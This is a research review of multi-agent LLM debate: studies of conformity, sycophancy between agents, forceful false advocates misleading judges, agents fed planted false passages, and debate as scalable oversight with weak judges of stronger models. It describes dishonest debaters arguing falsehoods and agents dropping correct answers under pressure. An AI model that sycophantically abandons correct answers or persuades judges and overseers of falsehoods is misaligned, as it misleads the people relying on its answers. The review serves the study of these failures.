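In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) studied majorities among agents solving logic puzzles, in which they must work out each player's role. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. One short example has three players and states that exactly one is a spy. Violet says the number of spies is odd, Uma says Violet is lying, and Xavier says exactly one of Violet and himself is a knave. Violet's statement is true, so she is not a knave and Uma is lying. Since Violet is not a knave, Xavier's statement would be true only if he were one, but knaves never tell the truth. So Xavier is lying and is not a knave, which makes him the spy, Violet the knight and Uma the knave.

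The agents first solve the whole puzzle alone. They then debate one player at a time, and every agent revises its full solution after each discussion. Before each discussion, Wu and colleagues sort the agents by whether they have identified that player's role correctly and whether they are in a majority, a minority, or a group with no majority. After the discussion, the researchers check whether each agent has the correct role for that player.

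Agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer over 97% of the time. Among agents that began in a wrong majority, gemini-2.5-flash reached the right role in 34.4% of cases, gpt-5-mini in 30.0% and the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite in 3.6%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to majority pressure, but an agent in a wrong majority starts with the wrong answer itself, and it could fail to correct it either because of peer pressure or because it can't solve that step. The roles that most agents get right are presumably easier, so the gap between 97% and 34% doesn't measure the effect of pressure. Agents in a correct minority are closer to the problem in Wynn and colleagues' groups, and they kept the right role more often than agents in a wrong minority corrected theirs.

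Debate also raised the share of these puzzles that the vote solved, from 17.3% to 69.3% with four players and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. Before debate, the average agent scored 35.3% on the four-player puzzles, about twice the vote's score. If both figures count only complete solutions, exactly one of the three agents must have been right at first in at least 54% of cases, and many of those groups must have reached the right solution after debate.

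The comparison does not show that their arguments were responsible, because the experiment has no condition in which agents revise alone for as long. On a four-player puzzle, each agent makes about ten attempts or contributions during the debate, against one before it. Wu and colleagues also asked another model, DeepSeek-R1, to rate the soundness of the arguments. Agents that followed highly rated arguments reached the right answer over 90% of the time. For those that did not, the rate was mostly below 55%. This suggests that sound reasons matter, though a rating model that can solve the puzzle may simply give higher ratings to arguments for the right answer.

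A puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so an agent can check a peer's argument line by line. But on a factual question, an agent that does not know how long Jupiter and Saturn take to rotate cannot catch a peer's mistake about the times. Diagnosis falls in between, because an agent can check a blood result against the record but must already know which diseases could produce it. Wu and colleagues also warn that their findings may not carry over to less structured tasks.

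### Being asked again, seeing answers and reading reasons

*The Cost of Consensus*, which also had agents revise alone, criticises earlier studies, including Wynn and colleagues', for not separating the effect of the prompt's structure from the effect of what the peers wrote. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate three possible causes of a changed answer.

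Five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro and disagreed on 1,048 of them. Of these, 1,040 had usable records, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. For each pair, the agent answered again in three separate calls, all starting from its first answer. The answer changed in 37.0% of cases when the agent was shown only its own answer and asked to reconsider, in 46.9% when it was also shown the four other agents' answers, and in 50.6% when their reasons were added. Most of the changes in such a debate would therefore probably have happened without peers.

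Hao and colleagues then sorted the pairs by the least information the agent had seen when it changed its answer. They use "strict conformity" for cases where an agent kept its answer when asked again but switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers without their reasons. This happened in 960 of the 3,277 pairs that were stable when asked again (29.3%). In another 487 pairs, the agent switched to a peer's answer only when it also read the reasons.

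| What went with the change | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being asked again | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Reading peers' reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Asking again and showing the answers each changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Showing the reasons had slightly the opposite effect, but a difference of 20 pairs could easily be chance. The agents that resisted a bare answer but gave way to an argument were no better than guessing at recognising a good argument.

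The 29.3% figure is uncertain because a model's answers vary from call to call. On GPQA, Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o each question three times with the same prompt, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers differed, even at a setting meant to remove most randomness. An agent that kept its answer in one call might have changed it in the next, so the figure for strict conformity probably includes some changes that peers did not cause. The prompt's wording also affected how often agents changed their GPQA answers, from 16.7% when it asked them to "reconsider" to 8.8% when it asked them to answer again.

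Other models behaved very differently. When asked again about MMLU-Pro questions on which their own copies had disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it could also see its peers' answers, which seems to have made it more stable. Strict conformity, recalculated from the published counts, was about 22% for DeepSeek and 39% for Qwen. DeepSeek's copies disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions, so there were few disagreements to resolve through debate.

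Exchanging answers and reasons did not make the group's final answers more accurate than reconsidering alone. The GPT-4o agents' vote scored 76.2% on their first answers and 77.35% after each agent reconsidered alone. It also scored 77.35% when the agents read one another's answers and reasons, which used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected 107 group answers but made another 107 wrong. Individual agents' accuracy on the disputed questions rose from 42.2% when reconsidering alone to 45.9% with full reasons, but an agent that joins an existing majority does not change the vote.

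### When a right answer has no supporters

Hao and colleagues also counted how often an agent with a correct answer switched to a peer's wrong one. These cases come from the disputed questions, and every agent had kept its answer when asked again.

| Peers who share the right answer | Cases | Switches after seeing answers | Switches after reading reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 98 | 68.4% | 95.9% |
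| 1 of 4 | 238 | 41.6% | 61.3% |
| 2 of 4 | 362 | 22.4% | 24.9% |
| 3 of 4 | 768 | 6.3% | 6.5% |

Ninety-four of 98 correct agents abandoned their answers when they had no supporters and faced a full set of opposing reasons. This is the most direct evidence that peer debate discards correct answers held by only one agent.

This result comes from an unusual group of questions. When four of five copies of a model answer wrongly, the model probably leans towards a wrong answer, and the fifth copy may have been right by luck. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues took 14,055 cases that GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had both answered correctly, whether or not their copies had disagreed. They showed each model three invented peers with the same wrong answer and one with the right answer. GPT-4o abandoned its answer in only 5.1% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.9%, and the abandoned answers tended to be ones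 the model was less confident in. A wrong majority therefore mainly affects answers the model was already unsure of, and those are also the questions for which people would want a debate.

The same willingness to switch lets agents correct errors. To compare the two directions fairly, Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many peers supported each agent, and counted wrong agents only if at least one peer was right. When agents saw only their peers' answers, right agents switched to a wrong answer in 24.4% of cases and wrong agents switched to the right one in 33.1%. When they also saw their peers' reasons, the rates rose to 32.1% and 40.4%. The rate of switching to the right answer was more than eight points higher in both conditions, but seeing reasons did not widen the gap. Reasons made agents more likely to switch in both directions, whereas the case for debate depends on good reasons persuading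 agents more than bad ones do.

Of the 1,811 agents that were wrong and had kept their answer when asked again, 891 had no peer with the right answer to copy. To test the effect of the number of right peers directly, Hao and colleagues gave wrong agents four peers and used the answer key to choose the peers' answers. When no peer was right, 5.6% of agents ended with the right answer. This rose to 14.0% with one right peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The peers gave no reasons, so only their answers can explain the rise.

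Plausible reasons for a wrong answer add to this effect. In another experiment, one invented peer gave a wrong answer to an agent whose prompt recorded a correct one. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when it came with no other text, 78.2% when it came with generic text that contained no argument about the question, and 87.0% when it came with a plausible false argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the generic text lowered adoption from 20.0% to 11.8%, while the false argument raised it to 37.2%. GPT-4o's rates are not typical, because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which it had already been easy to mislead. In 193 of the 500 cases, GPT-4o had also initially given the planted wrong answer itself, although its prompt recorded the correct one.

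Hao and colleagues tested an instruction against conformity, which did no better than Wynn and colleagues' payoff. They told agents to change their first answer only if they could name a concrete fault in it. When the researchers used the answer key to select agents that were right but at high risk of switching, the instruction raised that group's accuracy from 42.5% to 57.1%. Without the key, they could predict which agents would switch but not reliably whether switching would help. The instruction then prevented switches to right answers as well as to wrong ones, and had no detectable effect on accuracy.

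### Sycophancy between agents

Researchers often compare this behaviour to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, worry that such agreement can spread from one agent to the next and amplify the error. One of their measures is how often an agent that privately disagrees with a user's wrong claim endorses it anyway. The private answer, like Hao and colleagues' call without peers, lets researchers distinguish an agent that gives in from one that would have made the mistake alone.

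Another approach is to instruct agents how sycophantic to be. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) uses eight levels, from an agent that puts independent reasoning first to one that seeks harmony even if accuracy suffers. According to Wynn and colleagues' summary of the results, agents disagree less as a debate goes on, and this is accompanied by falling accuracy.

Kumarappan and Mujoo, in *Not Just RLHF*, dispute the common view that models conform because of the training that follows their general training on text. This later training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, and people may like being agreed with. In their tests, pressure from other agents turned right answers into wrong ones at rates of 44% to 98%. Base models from four families, which had not had this later training, showed the same pattern,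 and the training partly reduced it. They trace the effect to a few middle layers of the network, which combine how the message is framed with how strong the consensus appears. If they are right, removing sycophancy towards users would not by itself stop agents from conforming to each other.

### Agents that argue but keep their opinions

Qian found what looks like the opposite of conformity. Groups of two or three agents debated 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Some groups used only GPT-5.6 models, and others combined one GPT-5.6 model with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. All of these models are much newer than GPT-4o. At each turn, the agent received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile instruction to test every position, or no instruction about tone.

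The tone of the instructions had a large effect on what the agents said. Across the groups, they reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. Yet an agent's choice at its last turn matched its first choice in 92.2% to 96.6% of Qian's comparisons.

Forced opposition had just as little effect on which option agents chose. Qian privately instructed one agent in a mixed pair to oppose the other's conclusion. The share of the other agent's next replies that expressed strong agreement fell from 50.0% to 6.3%, but that agent changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, against 6.4% in the ordinary debates. Qwen did rate its own earlier statement of its reasons lower after the forced argument, giving it an average of 5.54 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.76 after neutral filler text.

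None of this measures accuracy, because these questions have no reference answer. A changed opinion is neither a correction nor a subversion, and an agent that keeps its opinion has not necessarily resisted an error. On factual questions, the same steadiness would preserve both right and wrong answers.

The difference between Qian's results and those of Hao and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. Hao's agents changed half of their answers, but only on questions that had already divided the group. If they never changed on the other questions, their rate over all 4,900 questions would be about 11%, compared with 3.4% to 7.8% in Qian's groups. Many of Qian's agents had little reason to change, since without any instruction about tone they already reported strong agreement with 64.7% to 92.4% of the messages they answered. Among turns where an agent strongly agreed with a peer's objection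 and Qian could compare options, the agent switched in all 35 turns in the GPT-only pairs and in about half of the turns in the mixed pairs.

The remaining difference could come from the newer models, the prompts or the questions. The questions could matter because it is easier to show by argument that a calculation is wrong than that an opinion is. Testing the same models with the same prompts on both kinds of question, and counting separately the questions on which they initially disagreed, would help distinguish these explanations.

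## A judge choosing between a true and a false advocate

In a debate between two assigned advocates, a majority can't sway the judge because each answer has exactly one speaker. The judge has only its own knowledge and what the advocates write. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested how a judge performs when the advocate of a false answer argues forcefully and the advocate of the true answer does not.

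The questions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One question is whether sharks can get cancer. They can, but many people believe they can't. For each question, one agent receives the correct answer and another receives one of the benchmark's plausible wrong answers.

The two agents also receive different instructions about tone. The first must explain its answer briefly and objectively, without persuasive techniques. The second must write a forceful, emotionally charged defence and may not express doubt or mention opposing evidence. Both have the same word limit, which Agarwal and Khanna varied from 30 to 300 words in steps of 30. Each agent writes once and cannot reply to the other.

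The judge then reads both answers in random order and picks the one it considers factually correct. It gives a one-sentence reason and rates its confidence from 1, a random guess, to 5, complete certainty. All three roles run on the same model. Agarwal and Khanna tried five open models that were small even for 2025, with 3 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Mistral 7B, Granite 3.2 8B, Phi-4 14B and Qwen 14B.

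### Weighting mistakes by confidence

The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna wanted a confident mistake to count for more than a hesitant one, so they also defined a confidence-weighted rate:

weighted rate = (sum of c over the judge's mistakes) / (sum of c over all questions)

Here c, the judge's confidence in one decision, is the product of two measurements. The first is the judge's own confidence rating out of 5, divided by 5. The second uses the probabilities the model assigns to "Answer A" and "Answer B" as alternative endings to the judge's prompt. It is the larger of the two after they are rescaled to add up to 1, so it lies between 0.5 and 1. In Agarwal and Khanna's example, the judge rates its confidence at 4 out of 5 and the second measurement is 0.92, so c = 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

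The table puts that decision, as a mistake, among four invented ones.

| Judge's choice | Own rating | From probabilities | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | 4/5 | 0.92 | 0.736 |
| False answer | 2/5 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| True answer | 5/5 | 0.98 | 0.980 |
| True answer | 4/5 | 0.90 | 0.720 |
| True answer | 3/5 | 0.70 | 0.420 |

The judge made two mistakes in five, so the plain override rate is 40%. The mistakes have a combined weight of 0.976 out of 3.096, so the weighted rate is 31.5%. If the judge had been as sure of its second mistake as it was of its best answer (c = 0.980), the weighted rate would have been 44.7%.

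The metric has some odd properties. Halving every confidence c leaves the weighted rate unchanged, so a judge that is certain of every answer scores the same as one that gives the same answers with uniformly low confidence. A judge can also score worse by becoming less sure of its right answers. The larger of the two probabilities may belong to the answer the judge did not choose in its written reply. If that reply is wrong, the formula weights the mistake by the model's confidence in the correct answer.

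Agarwal and Khanna chart the weighted rate but give no override rate for any model in their text, so their results are best read as patterns. Most models made the fewest confident mistakes when the answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. Above 120 words, Mistral's rate climbed again, Phi-4's stayed fairly low, and Llama's and Granite's rose mildly towards 300 words. The judges usually rated their confidence lower when they were wrong, but Phi-4's ratings stayed fairly high.

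Most of the models also did worse on TruthfulQA's ordinary questions than on its "adversarial" ones, which were chosen because an older model got them wrong. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that a judge is less suspicious of a question that doesn't look like a trick. That is possible, but the instructions don't label questions as adversarial or ordinary, so the judge would have to recognise the tricky ones by their wording.

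### Persuasion, style or ignorance

An override in this experiment does not necessarily mean that the forceful agent talked the judge out of a correct answer, because the judge gave no answer before reading the two arguments. One question asks for the historic Spanish football club, a founder of La Liga with a white and black kit, whose name begins with "Real". The correct answer is Real Unión, and the forceful agent argues for Real Madrid. A small model might well choose Real Madrid without reading either argument.

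Even with that baseline, the experiment could not separate the effect of a forceful tone from the effect of a good argument for a false claim, because the false side is always forceful and the true side is always calm. Separating them would also require debates in which both sides are calm, both are forceful, or only the true side is forceful. If tone matters, the judge should pick the truth more often when only its advocate is forceful.

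The design could also make judges look better than they are. Only the false answers come with emotional language, so a judge could score 100% by rejecting every answer that contains exclamation marks, without any knowledge of the subject. The results may therefore overstate or understate how easily argument misleads these models.

In Hao and colleagues' test with planted wrong answers, how often GPT-4o gave way depended on whether text accompanied the answer and on what that text contained. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested style more directly. For each of 1,142 questions, they had a model write a false claim that pointed to a wrong answer, then rewrite it in eight ways, including as clickbait, rumour, propaganda and conspiracy theory. A single agent then answered the question with one of these passages attached as extra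 information.

A false passage that was relevant to the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 points, depending on the model and the questions. True but irrelevant passages and meaningless filler changed it by at most 6 points. The style of the false passage mattered much less than this, as the eight styles multiplied the odds of an error by 0.67 to 1.28 compared with the plain false fact. If an agent got a question wrong half the time with the plain false fact, the other styles would change its error rate to between about 40% and 56%.

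These agents read one passage and no rival argument, so the test does not reproduce a judge's choice between two advocates. It still makes emotional language alone a less likely explanation for Agarwal and Khanna's overrides, since a relevant false claim can cause much of the harm even in plain prose.

### When the debaters know more than the judge

Two 2024 studies found that debate can make a judge much more accurate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues used questions about long stories. Two debaters read the story and argued for different answers, while the judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. Model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% when they had neither the debate nor the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%.

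With two answers to choose from, 48% is no better than a coin toss. The judge began with almost no relevant information, and the debaters supplied it. Suppose a woman in a story sells her boat, and the question is why. The honest debater says she owed money and quotes the scene in which the lender comes to collect. The dishonest one says she had grown afraid of the sea and quotes a scene with a storm. Both scenes may be in the story, but the judge now knows about a debt that the dishonest debater has to explain away.

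Quotations helped because software compared them with the story and marked those that matched. A dishonest debater could still quote selectively, but it could not get an invented line marked as a match. In Agarwal and Khanna's experiment, the judge could check a claim about sharks only against its own knowledge.

Khan and colleagues' debaters were also evenly matched, since both could use the same model and story and had the same freedom to persuade. To make debaters more persuasive, the researchers sampled several arguments and kept the one that a judge model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. More skill on both sides can help judges because it is easier to make a convincing case for an answer that the text supports. This is compatible with Agarwal and Khanna's results, since judges can still become less accurate when only the false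 side argues more forcefully.

The effect of debate also depends on the judge's starting accuracy. In Khan's published averages, debate raises a model judge's accuracy from 48% to 76%. The averages do not give the rates of correction and subversion, but one pair that would fit is a debate that corrects 75% of the judge's wrong answers and subverts 23% of its right ones. At those rates, a judge that starts at 90% would fall to about 77%, though a better-informed judge would probably lose fewer right answers.

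In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues tested debates in which the judges were weaker models than the debaters. On questions about a text that only the debaters could read, judges did better with a debate than when they answered directly. Results were mixed on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, where the debaters had no hidden text. On every kind of task, debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser tries to convince the judge of an assigned answer. But consultancy is an easier baseline to beat than a judge working alone, because the assigned answer was wrong about half the time.

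Most diagnostic debates have no text hidden from the judge, but the judge could still learn something from quotations if the debaters searched the medical literature and software verified what they quoted. Even then, debaters competing for the judge's approval could make arguments that carry no information about which answer is right.

### Honest agents with a false fact

The advocates in these experiments defend assigned answers, so one of them argues for a falsehood on purpose. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found in *When collaboration fails* that a single dishonest debater can make a group less accurate and more likely to agree on a wrong answer. Becker and colleagues studied groups in which every agent is honest but some have read something false, which could easily happen if an agent takes its facts from an inaccurate web page.

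Three copies of a model discussed each question. The researchers gave a false passage to none, one, two or all three of them, without warning them that it might be wrong. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, which are larger than most of the models in the experiments above but much weaker than the strongest models of 2026. The debates covered 98 multi-step factual questions, 114 everyday moral judgements and 183 questions from WinoGrande, a test of common sense in which the model fills in a blank.

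Becker and colleagues compared two ways of reaching a decision. Under the voting rule, the agents stated their answers after the third turn and voted anonymously. A tie led to another turn, up to a maximum of five. Under the rule they call consensus, the group's answer was the last speaker's final answer. The baseline was a majority vote among three independent answers, with the same number of agents reading the false passage. This baseline measures how much protection comes from the presence of uninformed agents alone.

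The table shows percentage accuracy on the factual questions and moral judgements. "Vote" and "last" are the two decision rules after a debate, and "independent" is the vote without a debate.

| Questions and model | None misinformed: vote | One: vote | One: last | One: independent | Three: vote | Three: last | Three: independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, Llama | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 51.7 | 37.4 | 40.1 | 31.3 |
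| Factual, GLM | 48.0 | 39.5 | 43.2 | 38.8 | 26.5 | 35.7 | 8.8 |
| Factual, GPT-OSS | 54.1 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 47.6 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| Moral, Llama | 90.4 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 87.7 | 43.3 | 49.4 | 32.2 |
| Moral, GLM | 87.7 | 77.8 | 70.5 | 85.1 | 44.2 | 48.2 | 20.2 |
| Moral, GPT-OSS | 88.6 | 73.1 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 30.1 |

With one misinformed agent, the debates stayed fairly accurate on the factual questions, but so did the independent votes, because the two agents without the false passage could outvote the third whether or not they had spoken to it. On the moral judgements, the vote after a debate scored 7 to 12 points below the independent vote. Debate gave the misinformed agent a chance to persuade a peer that would otherwise have helped outvote it.

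When all three agents were misinformed, debates did better than independent votes on both kinds of question, except on WinoGrande with Llama, where the debate's vote was 7 points lower. Debate may help because an agent that doubts the false passage can prompt the others to fall back on what they already know. All the misinformed groups were still far less accurate than a single agent that had not read the passage. For GPT-OSS, the accuracy of the debate's vote on the moral judgements fell from 88.6% to 43.0%, which is worse than guessing between two options.

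Whether voting or taking the last speaker's answer works better depends on how many agents have the false fact. With one misinformed agent, voting beat the last speaker by 7 to 13 points on the moral judgements. The misinformed agent spoke last in about a third of those debates, and under the last-speaker rule its answer became the group's. With all three misinformed, the last speaker did between about as well as the vote and 9 points better. Becker and colleagues suggest that an agent that has read the whole exchange combines the arguments better than a vote over a list of answers.

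Speaking order also affected the other agents. When an uninformed agent disagreed with the misinformed one, it adopted the false answer in 24% to 62% of cases if the misinformed agent spoke last in each turn, and in at most 17% if the misinformed agent spoke first. Agents apparently give extra weight to the most recent message. An experimenter who always has the same side speak last could therefore mistake the advantage of speaking last for a persuasive argument.

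Once Becker and colleagues randomised the order, the misinformed agents were not especially persuasive. When an uninformed agent disagreed with a misinformed one, it was no more likely to adopt the other's answer than when it disagreed with an uninformed peer. Part of this comparison favours the uninformed peers, which usually had the right answer when they disagreed. The false answer spread because the misinformed agent disagreed with its peers much more often, in 50% to 93% of pairs after the first turn, compared with 7% to 39% for uninformed agents.

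True information sometimes spread more effectively than false information. On WinoGrande, giving a helpful true passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent produced 25% to 28% of the loss from giving it to all three. On the factual questions, this advantage was smaller, and it was absent for GLM.

The passages in all of these debates were especially harmful because Becker and colleagues kept only those that two models, GLM and GPT-OSS, confirmed as misleading. Both models were also among the three being tested. On the moral and common-sense questions, the rejected passages lowered a single agent's accuracy by only a third to a seventh as much as the ones that were kept. An ordinary mistake on a web page would probably do less harm than the table suggests.

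Becker and colleagues reduced the damage by adding a one-sentence warning to every agent's instructions, which said that extra information might be unreliable and should be checked against the agent's own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting and up to 28 under the last-speaker rule. It made no significant difference when the passage was true or absent. When only one agent had the false passage, the warning helped in fewer cases, mostly by 6 to 10 points.

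Becker and colleagues also tried a separate agent that read the debate and listed its unsupported claims before the final vote. This changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never improved accuracy, and it lowered it on the moral judgements by 7 points for Llama and 8 for GLM. They think the list came too late, since the agents had already stated their answers. Such an agent may also cast doubt on true claims, because a debater can know a fact that the question does not mention.

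### Confidence as a warning sign

A judge that cannot rely on tone might use the debaters' confidence instead. A debater can state its confidence in words, but an instruction to sound certain makes this unreliable, as it did for Agarwal and Khanna's forceful agent. Software can also record the probability that the model assigned to each token as it wrote. If a model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens of unsound arguments than to those of sound ones, these probabilities could serve as a warning that is harder to fake than stated confidence.

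*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) examined this idea in debates about student essays. One agent argued for an essay's strengths, then a critic argued for its weaknesses, both running on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5-mini rated each argument for how well it followed instructions, justified its claims and used evidence. It also flagged severe failures, such as invented evidence, contradictions or a breach of the agent's role.

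The researchers used AUROC to measure how well token probabilities identified the flagged arguments. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed argument looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.804 for the supportive agent and 0.634 for the critic. Token probabilities also correlated about twice as strongly with the overall quality ratings for the supportive agent (0.335 on average) as for the critic (0.177).

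Keramati and colleagues suggest that a supportive argument is more predictable, while a critic has many possible objections to choose from. The critic's tokens were indeed less probable on average through the middle of its replies. A low probability may therefore mean only that the critic chose an unusual objection, which can still be correct.

The figures probably overstate how well the method works. For each result, the researchers tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the one that worked best. A companion paper, *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), gives the results for the two sets of essays separately. For the supportive agent's severe failures, the best summary in one set was the highest value among the first three tokens, which scored 0.849, and in the other it was the median of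 the first five, which scored 0.759. Someone who had to choose one summary in advance would probably do worse than the average of 0.804.

A judge in a factual debate has to decide which answer is true, but in the experiment GPT-5-mini rated the quality of arguments about essays. The researchers also did not test whether token probabilities predict which answer to a factual question is true, though they propose doing so with factual questions and mathematics. Token probabilities may be a poor guide on TruthfulQA in particular, because they reflect how expected a word is, and people repeat common misconceptions often enough that a model may find them easy to predict.

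### Training models to give way only when they should

One can train models to respond better to argument instead of giving the judge more signals. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) developed Persuasion-Balanced Training, which teaches a model both to resist bad arguments and to accept good ones.

The researchers began with trivia questions and two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model first answered alone, because a model that saw the other's answer tended to copy it. The models then took turns persuading and responding. The conversation branched at each turn, because software generated several replies from different instructions, such as to appeal to logic or emotion, or to resist or accept the other model's argument.

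Each reply received a score based on the answer key:

score of a reply = (1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0) + the scores of all the replies that follow it

For example, a reply with the right answer, followed by three alternatives that score 1, 0 and 1, gets 3 points. A reply that only says "I disagree" gets no point of its own but can score well if it leads to right answers. The researchers paired alternative replies from the same point in a conversation and trained the model to prefer the one with the higher score. They kept as many pairs that taught the model to hold on to a right answer as pairs that taught it to give up a wrong one.

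Training the models only to resist persuasion made them better at withstanding misinformation, but they also rejected good corrections. Training them both to resist harmful persuasion and to accept helpful persuasion raised average accuracy on a mixture of the two from 48.9% to 63.9% across three models. After this balanced training, Llama-3.1-70B adopted misinformation 38 percentage points less often in a separate test, and it stopped changing its answers when asked whether it was sure.

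The effect on debate itself was smaller. Before training, when Llama-3.1-70B debated with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the pair's accuracy differed by 8.7 points depending on which model spoke first. Balanced training largely removed that difference and raised the pair's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. After training, the stronger model usually improved the weaker one's accuracy, whichever spoke first. These are 2024 models, and the gains may differ for newer ones that are less easily swayed before training.

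Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that how confident the other agent sounded had little to do with whether a trained model switched answers. The model switched when it assigned a low probability to its own answer and a high probability to the proposed one. This is a sensible defence against a forceful tone, but it relies on the model's prior knowledge. A model that assigns a higher probability to Real Madrid than to Real Unión would still tend to choose Real Madrid, even if the agent arguing for Real Madrid did so calmly.

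## Two debaters checking another model's answer for errors

Debaters can also argue about whether a single answer contains a mistake. Chen, Niu and colleagues tested this in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, first posted in 2025 and presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They mainly used RealMistake, a set of answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 in which people have marked the errors. An answer counts as wrong if it breaks any instruction in the original request.

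RealMistake has three tasks. In the first, GPT-4 wrote a mathematics word problem to a list of requirements. In the second, it decided whether evidence supported the claims in a sentence, and in the third, whether a factual question could be answered. GPT-4 made an error in about 62% of its 140 answers to each task. If the requirements call for a whole-number solution and GPT-4's problem has a solution of 7.5, a debater can prove the error by showing the calculation.

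Chen and colleagues used either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B as both the first debater and the judge. The second debater was Mistral Small, DeepSeek-R1, or the other of the first two models, which makes six pairs. Most of these models date from 2024 and early 2025.

Different models tend to misjudge different answers, so a perfect judge that always sided with whichever debater was right would make 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than the better debater alone. For example, if one model misjudges 40 answers, the other misjudges 50, and both misjudge the same 25, the perfect judge makes 25 mistakes instead of 40. This estimate is generous because, as with Choi and colleagues' oracle, it counts lucky guesses. Even if both debaters chose between the two possible verdicts by tossing coins, a perfect judge would make half as many mistakes as either of them.

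### Scoring missed errors and false alarms

The main measure is the F2 score, which penalises missed errors more than false alarms. It combines precision P, the share of flagged answers that really are wrong, with recall R, the share of wrong answers that the system flags:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

On the mathematics task, GPT-4o-mini working alone flagged 85 of the 87 wrong answers and 44 of the 53 correct ones. Its precision was 85/129, or 65.9%, and its recall was 85/87, or 97.7%. The formula gives 5 × 0.659 × 0.977 / (4 × 0.659 + 0.977) = 0.891, or 89.1 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100.

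The paper also gives F1 scores, which weight precision and recall equally, so the underlying counts can be calculated from the two scores. The next table gives these counts for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on the mathematics task, and for a rule that flags every answer.

| Method | Wrong answers flagged (of 87) | Sound answers flagged (of 53) | F2 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 | 44 | 89.1 | 67.1% |
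| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 74 | 15 | 84.7 | 80.0% |
| Competition | 30 | 4 | 39.3 | 56.4% |
| Consensus | 83 | 29 | 90.2 | 76.4% |
| Collaboration | 84 | 32 | 90.5 | 75.0% |
| Flag everything | 87 | 53 | 89.1 | 62.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 alone gave the most correct verdicts but had a lower F2 score than a rule that flags every answer as wrong. Averaged over the three tasks, that rule scores about 89, and the best model or debate scores 86.3. F2 can therefore rise when a checker flags more answers, even if it is no better at telling right from wrong. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama collaborated on the mathematics task, they flagged 135 of the 140 answers. Their F2 score was 90.1, slightly above that of either model alone, but they gave fewer correct verdicts (65.7%, against 67.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 67.9% for Llama).

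### Three ways to debate an error

In the competition condition, modeled on the debates of Kenton and colleagues, one debater must argue that the answer contains an error and the other that it does not. They debate every answer, so even when both models reached the same verdict alone, one has to argue against that verdict.

Under consensus, the agents revise towards agreement, as in the peer debate of Du and colleagues.

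Chen and colleagues propose collaboration as a third protocol. Both models first check the answer alone, and if they agree, their verdict stands without a debate. If they disagree, each receives a verdict to defend, but the prompt describes the goal as shared truth-seeking. Each debater must propose two to four checks that could settle the disagreement and apply them to both sides. It must also quote the requirements, address the other side's best point, name a weakness in its own argument and state its confidence. As in Khan and colleagues' debates, software checks the quotations before the judge reads the exchange.

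The table gives average F2 scores over the three tasks, with the better of the two models alone as the baseline.

| First debater and judge | Second debater | Better model alone | Competition | Consensus | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
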